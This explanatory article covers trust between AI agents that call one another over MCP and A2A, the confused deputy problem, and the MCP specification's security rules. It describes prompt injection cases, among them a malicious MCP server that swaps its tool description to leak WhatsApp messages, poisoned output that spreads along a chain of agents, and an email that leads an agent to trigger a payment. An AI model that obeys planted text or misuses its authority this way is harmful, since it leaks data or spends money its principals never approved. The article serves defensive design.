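# Directional trust between calling and called AI agents

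## Calling another agent and being called by one

Directional trust is the principle that when one AI agent hands work to another, trust in each direction is separate and needs its own grounds. The two agents run different risks because the calling agent lets outside text influence its decisions, while the called agent lets an unfamiliar agent direct how it uses its authority.

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions as well as write text. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, describes such a system as one or more reasoning modules that can split up a task, call tools, retrieve data, update a memory and delegate work. According to the paper, agency matters because a model's output can become an operation that changes something in the world. An incorrect sentence that would misinform a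 chatbot's reader may cause an agent to make a payment.

In its decision loop, an agent reads its context (its instructions, earlier messages and documents it has fetched), chooses an action, carries it out and reads the result, which joins the context for the next round. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe the same cycle as data, model, agent, action and then new data. Reading the result matters most for trust, because the result may be text that somebody else wrote, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions given by its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) from instructions in a document it has just opened. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) lists user input, documents, webpages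 and tool outputs as places where it can appear.

### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets AI applications use tools and data from servers. Anthropic released it because every new data source had needed its own connector. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP as reducing the connectors needed for N applications and M tools from N × M to N + M. For example, ten applications and a hundred tools need 1,000 connectors if each pair has its own, but 110 if all of them support one standard.

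In MCP, the caller is the host, the application that runs the model, manages its connections and asks the user for consent. The host creates a separate client for each server it connects to. The servers are the called side, and they offer tools (functions to run), resources (data to read) and prompts (reusable templates). One design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation, which stays with the host, or see into other servers.

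The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a whole task to another. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) calls the agent that formulates the task the client agent and the one that acts on it the remote agent. The remote agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes the agent, its skills and how to authenticate to it. The task may finish at once or run for days, and its output is called an artifact. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the client agent sees the card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

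Companies like this arrangement because they can cooperate without showing each other how their systems work. But Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that the same opacity makes it harder to debug a failure, verify the work or assign liability. The A2A Project's documentation describes using the two protocols together, with agents communicating through A2A while each uses MCP internally to reach its tools.

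MCP and A2A each began at a single company and now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, a specialised body within the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees much of the world's open-source software. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the newly formed body in December 2025, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers. Google launched A2A in April 2025 with over 50 partner companies, and the Linux Foundation (2025) took it on that June. IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and the first stable version of A2A followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). A2A moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, as Axios first reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

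Both protocols are now used outside the lab. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) report close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, to the agents inside individual apps.

### Trust in each direction

People who deal with strangers treat the two directions of trust separately without much thought. A bank asks a new customer for a passport, and the customer looks into whether the bank is sound, since the passport is not evidence of that.

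An agent that receives a call has to establish who is calling, which is authentication, and decide what that caller may do, which is authorization. The calling agent has to judge whether the other agent can do the work, will handle what it receives properly, and will return something fit to act on. The caller's own credentials, however strong, don't help it judge any of this.

A remedy can therefore work in one direction but not the other. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) treats the choice of a called agent as a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. It proposes that good providers describe their abilities in probabilities, callers screen providers before trusting them, and a reputation system track results and detect changes in performance. These measures inform the caller, but they would give a supplier whose agent joined the scheme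 no reason to believe that a given request came from a real customer.

*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) treats the participants, the authority relations between them, the information they exchange, how they work together and the records left afterwards as distinct objects of trust, each needing its own kind of check. This division is finer than one based on direction alone. It is sound, and directional trust is best treated as a minimum, because even within one direction a caller may be certain who sent a reply but have no grounds for believing it.

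### Two messages, four exposures

The simplest call consists of a request and a reply. Each message leaves one agent and enters the other, so the call creates four exposures.

| Message | Calling agent | Called agent |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Outbound: data, and sometimes credentials, leave it | Inbound: instructions enter it |
| Reply | Inbound: content enters it | Outbound: data leaves it, after any action it took on the request |

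Inbound risk is harm from content that enters an agent's decision loop and changes what the agent does. In computer security terms, this is a threat to integrity, since the agent's decisions stop following from what its principal wants. Outbound risk is harm from data, credentials or actions that leave the loop. Confidentiality is lost when data or credentials leave, while an outbound action is itself the harm when it is a payment, deletion or booking that the principal never wanted.

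An attack usually begins with inbound harm and ends with outbound harm. A planted instruction does no damage until the agent acts on it, for example by sending a file or placing an order. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* lists prompt injection and data exfiltration (the leaking of sensitive data through an agent's outputs or unauthorised calls) as separate threats with separate defences. Defences against injection include input filtering and checks on tool calls, while those against exfiltration include data-loss prevention and audit logs. A defender who treats the two threats separately has two chances to stop the same attack.

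MCP now closely fits the two-message picture. Its version of 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless, so each request carries its own details and no session links it to the one before. If a server needs something more, such as the user's confirmation, it replies that it needs input, and the client resends the original request with the answer attached. The server can no longer start such an exchange itself, as it could in earlier versions. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance that the US National Security Agency issued in May, criticised that earlier design for reversing the usual pattern in which clients ask and servers answer.

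An A2A task can go back and forth for much longer. Lotfi and colleagues divide it into six stages, and in one of them the remote agent may pause any number of times to ask for more information or fresh authentication. Each round adds another pair of messages and the same four exposures. The agent that offers the skill remains the called agent, whichever side is asking the question.

The caller is also exposed before any real work begins. To choose an agent to call, it reads an agent card or, in MCP, a server's list of tools. This brings outside text that nobody has to vouch for into the caller's decision loop. The skills on an agent card are self-asserted, as Lotfi and colleagues stress, and the protocol has no mechanism for verifying them. A signature on the card, which is optional in A2A, can help show where the card came from but not whether the agent is good at what it offers.

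### What each side stakes

The calling agent and the called agent each have one inbound and one outbound exposure, but they risk different things. A called agent puts at risk the authority behind the skills it offers, while a calling agent puts at risk its judgement and, with it, every permission it holds, including those unrelated to the call.

Each skill of a called agent relies on some authority, such as access to a database or an account to charge, and a hostile request can misuse only what the skill can reach. That may still be a lot, because operators often give a skill more authority than it needs. The NSA gives the example of the MCP server for GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. A user who connects it grants blanket access, so the tools may be able to read and write in all of that user's repositories, private and public. Malicious or compromised tools could then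 copy private material into public view. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when a less privileged party induces it to misuse authority it legitimately holds, and any called agent with generous permissions could become one.

The calling agent has no comparable boundary. By default, the reply enters the same context the model uses to choose its later actions. If the reply can influence one of those choices, it can influence others, and the agent will carry them out with whatever permissions it has.

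Researchers have demonstrated this in a case that the NSA also describes. They connected an AI application to a trusted MCP server for WhatsApp, then added a malicious server alongside it. The malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated the application into exposing message data from the WhatsApp server without notifying the user or getting approval. To avoid detection, the malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to the hostile one after its second use. The attack abused the WhatsApp connection's permission to access private messages.

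This was a demonstration, not a theft from real users, but it casts doubt on a common description of MCP. Lotfi and colleagues contrast A2A's independent peers with MCP servers, which they describe as subordinate tool providers "under full host control". In the WhatsApp case, the host controlled the connections and the two servers had no link to each other, but the data still got out because the caller itself fetched it. A host can therefore control which servers it connects to without controlling how their text affects its model.

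The asymmetry is weaker when the called agent also runs on a language model, as many do. A request then enters the called agent's decision loop, just as a reply enters the caller's, so the called agent's judgement is at risk too. The authority behind its skills then includes everything the model answering the request can access, whether or not the agent card mentions it.

The two agents are still in different positions. The operator of a called agent decides in advance which skills to offer to outsiders, and can run those skills with few permissions. A calling agent receives the reply in the middle of a task for its principal, while it holds the permissions it was given for that task. Its developer can isolate replies from the rest of the work, but that isolation has to be built.

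### A quote and the freight behind it

Suppose a company's purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for a quote on two hundred pumps. To guarantee a delivery date, the supplier's agent asks a carrier's agent to book freight. The carrier's agent confirms, the supplier's agent returns a price and a date, and the purchasing agent compares the offer with others.

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a hypothetical restaurant manager's agent that reads the restaurant's inventory over MCP and uses A2A to get prices and delivery terms from suppliers' agents. The Agentic AI Foundation lists supply chains among the fields where companies already run A2A in production.

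Each agent has its own permissions. The purchasing agent can read the company's stock records and its contracts with rival suppliers, and can issue purchase orders. The supplier's agent can read the price list and every customer's discounts, and can charge freight to the supplier's account. The carrier's agent can assign space on trucks and send bills. There are two calls, so there are eight exposures.

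| Exposure | Purchasing agent calls supplier's agent | Supplier's agent calls carrier's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Caller, outbound | The quantity and deadline show the supplier how badly the company needs the pumps | The customer's address goes to the carrier, and the supplier takes on a freight charge |
| Callee, inbound | The request could push the supplier's agent towards a discount or disclosure that this customer should not get | A false booking could tie up a truck |
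| Callee, outbound | The quote reveals prices and stock, and a careless one reveals other customers' terms | The confirmation reveals free space and commits the carrier to a date |
| Caller, inbound | Text in the quote could steer the purchasing agent's next steps, including its orders from other suppliers | Text in the confirmation could steer the supplier's agent, including the price it quotes |

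The supplier's agent appears in both columns because the company calls it and it calls the carrier. It therefore bears all four kinds of exposure in a single transaction. "Caller" and "callee" are roles in a single call, not types of agent. Lotfi and colleagues allow for this by modelling an attacker who may act as a client, a server, or an intermediary that is both.

An intermediary can also turn one kind of exposure into another. The company asked only for a quote, which sounds like a request for information, but this led to a booking on the supplier's account. The purchasing agent has no account with the carrier and no right to charge one. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* warns that delegation can widen authority in this way unless explicit rules govern what passes from one agent to the next. If the company was never serious about buying, the supplier has paid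 for a truck because a stranger requested a quote.

Content also travels back along the chain. Suppose the carrier's confirmation contains a planted instruction, and the supplier's agent copies the confirmation into its quote. The instruction then reaches the purchasing agent, whose owner has never dealt with the carrier and may not know it exists. The NSA describes this mechanism as poisoned output, in which a downstream agent trusts another agent's output and reads passive content as a prompt, and the malicious text spreads through the workflow. Checking the supplier's identity does not protect the purchasing company, because the supplier's agent is genuine and sent the quote in good faith.

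The carrier has the opposite difficulty. An early specification from the A2A Project defines a client as an application or agent that makes requests on behalf of a user or another system. When the supplier's agent books the truck, it is unclear which applies. The agent acts for the supplier, which will pay, but the purchasing company's request prompted the booking. A2A authenticates one hop at a time, so the carrier's agent can confirm that the booking came from the supplier's agent, but that check doesn't establish whether anyone at the supplier wanted the truck.

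## The confused deputy problem

In the pump example, the supplier's agent charges freight to an account that the customer cannot use, because the customer asked for a quote. Security engineers have called this kind of problem the confused deputy problem since 1988, when Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described how a customer of a computer company destroyed the company's billing records without breaking into anything.

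### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy calls it "a nearly true story". It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a Fortran compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Tymshare wanted statistics on which language features people used. Its engineers had the compiler write these to a file in SYSX, so they gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

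SYSX also held the billing file, BILL. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the bills.

Checking the compiler's identity could not have prevented this, because the compiler was genuine and the customer was allowed to run it. A stricter check would only have confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The operating system could not determine whether the compiler was relying on its own permission or the customer's.

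Hardy considers the obvious patches. The compiler could refuse file names outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access there. Refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until engineers gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. The same can happen to an agent when its operator connects another tool.

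Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and had no way to specify which one to use. The engineers added a system call that let a program select one. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would then correctly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the fix.

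### Access lists and capabilities

The compiler's permission to write in SYSX is an example of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to doors without keys that open for the right person. Unix files work this way. A program asks for a file by name, and the request succeeds or fails without the program presenting any particular permission.

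Ambient authority usually relies on an access list, a record kept with each file of who may use it. A program supplies the file's name, and the system separately checks whether that program has the right to open it. The name can therefore come from one party and the right from another, as happened at Tymshare.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants a right to it. In Hardy's alternative design, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer with no right to BILL would have no capability for it, and so could not make the compiler write to it.

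Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities differ in how a program refers to a file, which is where the compiler went wrong. The two systems can look interchangeable in a table of users against files, where an access list is a column and one user's set of capabilities is a row, because the table leaves out this difference.

The main objection to capabilities is that owners lose control of access, because anyone who holds a reference can use it or pass it on, and the owner cannot take it back. Miller and colleagues reply that in a well-built system a holder can pass a capability only to a party it already has a capability to reach, so withholding that second capability prevents the transfer. To be able to revoke access, the owner can hand out a capability to a forwarder instead of the file, and later disable the forwarder.

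This is convincing for a single operating system that keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data. It is less convincing for agents at different companies, whose credentials are often strings of characters that anyone who sees them can copy. Miller and colleagues accept that capabilities can spread in a system that cannot distinguish transferring a capability from transferring data.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), found a more serious limit. They consider a program free of confused deputy attacks if, for every protected location, the attacker either cannot affect what ends up there or could have written it directly. By this definition, capabilities prevent the attack when the attacker chooses the target, as in Hardy's case, but can fail when the deputy already holds the right to the target and the attacker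 influences what it writes there. For example, a web server may pass an attacker's text into a database it is entitled to update. They proved that capabilities stop every attack if programs obey certain restrictions, but those restrictions rule out almost all practical programs. A purchasing agent is in the same position as the web server, because it needs the right to place orders and outside text can influence what it orders.

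### A formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the problem for agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (user, resource) belongs to R if that user may access that resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when an authenticated user's request leads the agent to access a resource for which

(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R.

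The agent uses its own permissions when it should use the user's. In one example, an employee asks to see everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, so it answers even though authentication worked correctly.

Suppose the purchasing agent asks the supplier's agent what discount a competitor gets. The purchasing company has no right to that record, but the supplier's agent can read it because it needs the discounts to prepare quotes. If the supplier's agent answers, it is acting as a confused deputy.

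The freight booking is harder to classify. The customer has no right to charge the supplier's account, but the supplier's agent does, so the condition holds even if the customer is honest and the supplier is glad to make the booking. Taken literally, the condition would rule out many useful services, such as payment gateways, which move money through banking systems that shoppers cannot access.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, avoids this problem by asking whether the requester was entitled to cause the action, not whether they could perform it themselves. A shopper is entitled to cause a payment, so the gateway is carrying out legitimate delegation. The compiler records its own statistics on its own behalf, as housekeeping. It acts as a confused deputy only when it overwrites the bill, because the customer chose that file and had no right to cause a write to it.

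By this test, whether the agent that booked the freight was a confused deputy depends on the supplier's policy. If the supplier has decided that anyone who asks for a guaranteed date may trigger a booking, the agent did its job, and an occasional unneeded truck is a business cost. If only a confirmed order may trigger one, the agent was a confused deputy. Somebody has to write that policy down, because permission to charge the account doesn't specify what may trigger a booking.

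Gallo also proves that no rule based only on an agent's permissions can separate the good charge from the bad one. The supplier's agent would use the same credential for the same operation in both cases, so the rule must allow both or forbid both. Tying the credential to its rightful holder doesn't help, because the rightful holder is the one making the charge. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it explains why stronger authentication keeps failing to solve the problem.

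### Confused by a request or by a reply

An agent can become a confused deputy through a request from its caller or content it reads, including a reply from something it called. Recent work uses the term for both cases.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which an agent without permission makes a request to one that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as properly authorised. According to the paper, language models are especially prone to this because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) instead defines a confused deputy as an agent led by injected content to use its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

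The supplier's agent is vulnerable to both. The purchasing agent can also become a confused deputy, even though it is only a caller here. Text in the quote might lead it to cancel an order with a rival supplier, which the purchasing agent has the authority to do but the author of the text does not.

Requests are easier to guard against than replies. A called agent receives an explicit request, so it can at least check what the requester is allowed to have. A caller treats a reply as information, so if the reply contains a hidden request, nothing prompts the caller to check anyone's rights.

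*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which both routes occur in one chain. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and pays. The email's content confused the first agent, whose request then confused the finance agent. The payment service can authenticate its immediate caller, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email started the process.

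### Is prompt injection a confused deputy?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, as engineers often do. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. David C points out that programmers can fix this properly by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

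Siu and colleagues distinguish the confused deputy problem from indirect prompt injection. The former starts with an authenticated user who lacks a right, whereas the latter starts with an unauthenticated source and requires that the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Without that requirement, the definition of indirect prompt injection would include harmless cases. For example, a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F also comes from an unauthenticated source, but an agent asked to follow the recipe should do what it says.

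Much of this disagreement is about who counts as the requester. If the requester is the user, a purchasing agent that obeys planted text is not a confused deputy, because the user may place orders. If the requester is whoever wrote the text, the case fits Hardy's pattern, because the writer cannot place orders but uses the text to get an agent that can to place one. Treating the writer as the requester makes more sense, because the order serves the writer's purpose. *DelegateGuard* (2026) takes the same view, calling this the classic confused deputy problem, reached through the content the agent was asked to read.

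Even so, misusing authority and failing to tell data from instructions are different faults, and each can occur alone. Hardy's compiler used the file name it received as a file name, not as an instruction. The request for salaries was also an ordinary instruction from a real user. Conversely, planted text can make a model with no tools write a misleading summary, even though the model has no authority to misuse.

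A successful prompt injection against an agent with real permissions usually exploits both the model's confusion of data with instructions and the agent's authority. The confusion lets the attacker in, and the authority determines how much damage follows. Perfectly separating data from instructions would therefore not prevent the harm in the salary example. Limiting the agent's authority would reduce the damage in both cases, but it would not stop an attacker from directing how the agent uses a permission it needs for its work.

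Impersonation, in which one party passes for another, is a different problem, and the usual remedy is better authentication. Hardy's customer did not need to impersonate anyone. Prompt injection resembles impersonation inside the model, where a stranger's text passes for the user's, but the agent still presents its true identity to every outside service.

### One stream of text

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for this impersonation inside models. Developers tag text to mark whether it comes from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which source the model took a passage to have. The training passages were identical except for their tags, so the classifiers could learn only from the tags. The researchers then tagged an entire conversation about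 gardening as the user's. Style outweighed the tags, and passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning, with an average score of 85%, against 2% for user text. An attacker who can imitate a trusted source may therefore gain its authority without stealing a credential.

Hardy's compiler received the file name in a place meant for file names. In an agent, by contrast, instructions, emails, webpages and tool outputs all become a single sequence of tokens, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains, and the same layers of the model process the whole sequence with no hard boundary between its parts.

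Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put a formal limit on what such a model can do. Suppose half the text is trusted and half is not. The best possible guess about where a piece of text came from, judging by its representation inside the model, is wrong at a rate of

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of text look in that representation. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At 0.9, the best guess is wrong one time in twenty, and only at 1 is it never wrong.

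The overlap is certain for single words, because "write" starts with the same representation whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume some overlap for words in context, which matter more to what the model does, and cite successful attacks as support. Their result rules out a guarantee of perfect prevention inside models of this design. It does not measure how often a well-trained model will fail, and it does not apply where a separate program decides whether an action may go ahead. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers still do not know whether instructions and data can be fully separated inside a model.

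The model also makes the fault harder to find. Hardy's engineers could in principle have examined every place where the compiler wrote a file. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes, so an agent may ignore a piece of text in testing and act on it later.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, therefore treats the model as an untrusted part of the system and examines how the surrounding software handles its output. Giving an agent a refund tool is different from authorising a particular refund. The software may check that an account number has the right format, but that does not establish that the money should go there. If it then pays whatever account the model proposes, the account number is like Hardy's file name, because an outsider can choose it and the software will act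 on it using the agent's authority. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three widely known toolkits for building agents. All of them limit which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the specific values in a call are authorised, so developers who want that check have to add it.

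## What the MCP and A2A specifications require of each side

The toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic examined leave developers to check whether an agent may make a particular payment. The MCP and A2A specifications assign some duties of this kind in advance. Both use three words common in internet standards to show how binding each duty is. MUST marks an absolute requirement, so software that ignores it does not conform. SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY, or its synonym OPTIONAL, marks a free choice.

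The words have this force only in capitals, according to a draft overview of the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). This matters because some of MCP's most important duties are in lower case.

### Consent and tool descriptions in MCP

The draft overview requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before they invoke any tool or expose user data to a server, but it states both requirements with a lower-case "must". It also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and the capitalised instruction that follows is only that developers SHOULD build consent into their applications. Model Context Protocol (2025) used the same lower-case wording about user data in the previous revision. A host that never shows a consent screen can therefore still claim to conform, even though it goes against the designers' stated wishes.

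Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives more detail at the same SHOULD level. There SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a tool call. Applications SHOULD show which tools the model can use, signal when it uses one and ask for confirmation. But MCP also lets the model find and call tools by itself, and it prescribes no specific interface. A company can let its purchasing agent place orders overnight with nobody watching without breaking the rules.

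A stricter rule covers annotations, the short statements a server can attach to a tool to describe its behaviour. Clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The rule does not define a trusted server, so each host has to decide which servers qualify. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four yes-or-no hints that annotations can give: whether the tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with the outside world. By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can change and destroy things.

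The rule also doesn't cover a tool's description, the free text that the model reads to learn what the tool is for, because the description is a separate field from the annotations. The hostile text in the WhatsApp demonstration was in the descriptions. The draft overview extends distrust to descriptions of tool behaviour in general, but with a lower-case "should". A client can't ignore descriptions, because the model needs them to choose a tool.

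The malicious server in that demonstration also changed its description after the second use. MCP now forbids a server from varying its list of tools as a side effect of other requests on the same connection, which seems to rule out this change. The list may still change over time, so a server that changed its description on a set date would not break any rule about lists. *Tools* sets out no duty to ask the user to approve a tool again when its description changes.

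Under the Model Context Protocol's rules on tools, servers MUST validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. Clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, validate results before passing them to the model, set timeouts and keep logs.

The written requirements place the heavier burden on the called side. Three of the server's four duties protect the server itself, so its operator has a strong incentive to carry them out. The fourth, sanitising outputs, protects the caller. It may catch a planted instruction when an honest server passes on text from a stranger's email. But a dishonest server will not remove an instruction it planted itself, and the client cannot check whether the output was sanitised. Only the client's own measures would work against a dishonest server, and these are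 recommended rather than required.

The requirements for structured results are also stricter for the server than for the client. A server may publish a schema, a formal description of the fields a result will contain. If it does, its results MUST match the schema, and clients SHOULD check that they do. For a price quote, the check could confirm that the price is a number and the delivery date is a date. It would not catch an instruction in a remarks field, where any text is valid.

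### Tokens and their audience

MCP uses OAuth for authorization. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one application access to data held by another without sharing a password. The application receives an access token, a string of characters that it sends with each request. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps:

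1. The client sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it and points to a file that names its authorization server, the service that issues tokens.
2. The client asks the authorization server for a token and names the MCP server it intends to use.
3. The user approves the request in a browser.
4. The client receives the token and includes it in every request to the MCP server.
5. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and was issued for it.

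Finally, an MCP server MUST accept only tokens that name it as their audience, meaning the server they are meant for. The client MUST name the target server when it requests a token, even if the authorization server does not support this, and it MUST NOT send the target server any token that was not issued by that authorization server.

Suppose the purchasing agent uses MCP to reach both the supplier's server and the company's own accounting server. A dishonest supplier could copy the token it receives and present it to the accounting server, which must refuse it because the token names the supplier's server. The caller's protection against a dishonest server therefore depends on checks by other servers. It also depends on the authorization server, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that tokens name their intended server only when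 the authorization server supports this.

Under the same rule, a server that calls another service MUST NOT pass on the token it received from its client. It needs a separate token from the other service's authorization server. If the supplier ran an MCP server that booked freight through the carrier's API, it would have to book with its own credential. The carrier would then never receive the customer's token, but it also wouldn't learn who the customer is unless the supplier sent that information some other way.

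The Model Context Protocol specification addresses one form of the confused deputy problem by name. Some MCP servers are proxies between many clients and a single outside service. The service may identify the proxy by the same fixed ID whichever client is using it, so one client could end up using permission that a user gave for another. Such a proxy MUST obtain the user's consent for each client that registers with it automatically. This problem is narrower than the one Hardy described. The rule ensures that the user agreed to the client, but it doesn't govern what the client's later requests lead the server to do.

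Authorization is OPTIONAL in MCP, so every MUST about tokens applies only to implementations that choose to use them. An implementation that supports authorization over HTTP SHOULD follow the authorization specification. One that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges messages directly with the host SHOULD NOT, and instead takes its credentials from its environment, such as a key in the computer's settings.

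Tokens also tend to gain permissions. A scope is a named permission within a token, such as reading files. Clients SHOULD ask only for the scopes they need, but the server specifies which those are, and clients MUST treat those scopes as authoritative for the current operation. If a later request needs another scope, the server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope. The client then asks for a new token that combines the scopes it requested before with the new one, which preserves the permissions other operations need. As a result, a long-running agent's token can come to cover much more than its current step requires. A person may have to approve each increase, but no rule in this procedure reduces the permissions once the step is over.

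An attacker who controls one authorization server may trick a client into sending that server a code or token issued by an honest one. In a post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) says this mix-up attack is more prevalent where one client deals with many servers, as in MCP. Clients MUST now record which authorization server they expect a response from and compare it with the issuer named in the response. Authorization servers SHOULD include their name, but this is not yet compulsory. If a server omits its name and has not announced that it supplies it, the client proceeds. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later revision.

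The guidance on tools that keep track of earlier calls uses Miller and colleagues' distinction between names and capabilities. A server may return a handle, a string that identifies something such as a shopping basket or an open browser, and the model repeats it in later calls. For a server that authenticates its callers, Model Context Protocol advises that "a handle is a name, not a capability", and that the server should check on every call whether the caller may use it. A server that does not authenticate callers cannot make this check, so anyone who holds the handle can use it. The handle should therefore be hard to guess and should expire. This advice is sound, but it is design guidance, not a protocol requirement.

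### Requests from the server to the client

Until July 2026, an MCP server could send three kinds of requests to its client as well as answer the client's requests. In sampling, the server requested text from the client's model, so a tool could use a language model without its developer having to supply one. In elicitation, the server requested information from the user, such as a missing account name. It could also request the client's roots, the folders the server was supposed to work in.

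The designers meant servers to send these requests while handling something the client had asked for. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, a design record, explains that the earlier text only recommended this, and that one optional channel let servers send requests unprompted. The proposal turned the recommendation into a MUST. One reason was security, since a client can better judge whether to answer a server's question if it knows which of its own requests the question relates to. Developers had almost nothing to change, because a search of GitHub found only one project that sent unprompted requests, and it belonged to the proposal's author.

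The July revision went further and allowed the server to ask questions only in its replies. Model Context Protocol states that a user is "never prompted out of nowhere", because every question traces back to something the user or the user's agent started.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* no longer requires the server, the called side, to remember the exchange. The server can instead store its state in a string that the client, the caller, returns with the answers. The client MUST return the string unchanged and MUST NOT inspect it. The server MUST treat the returned string as if an attacker had written it. If the string affects access or business decisions, the server has to protect it cryptographically and reject any copy that fails the check. It SHOULD also tie the string to one user, one request and a short period, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere.

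MCP still supports elicitation, in which a server asks the user for information through the client. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a server may use a form in the client to ask for names and email addresses, but it MUST NOT use one to ask for passwords, access tokens or payment credentials. For those, it has to send the user to a web page so that the secret never passes through the client or the model's context. The client MUST show which server is asking, let the user decline, and let the user review and change the answers on a form before sending them. Before opening a web page, the client MUST show the address and get the user's consent.

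MCP places stricter duties on the client when a server requests information from the user than when the model calls a tool. The host MUST let the user refuse a server's request for information, even if it is only for a name, but only SHOULD let the user refuse a tool call, even one that deletes files.

Elicitation could help with the freight booking. If the supplier offered its quotes through an MCP server, the server could respond to a request for a guaranteed date by asking whether the customer accepts a freight charge. The answer would settle whether the customer wanted the truck, which the original request left unclear. In the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, describes a similar plan for tools that confirm the cost of a new project with the user before creating it.

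Sampling is now deprecated. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling and Logging* gives mainly practical reasons. Few clients had supported sampling since its introduction in November 2024. Implementing it properly required human approval, a choice of model and several security measures, and server developers could connect directly to a model provider instead. The proposal also calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features, because it opens a way to inject prompts and extract data through the client. Sampling still works, but Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) advises new software not to adopt it. It could be removed as early as the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

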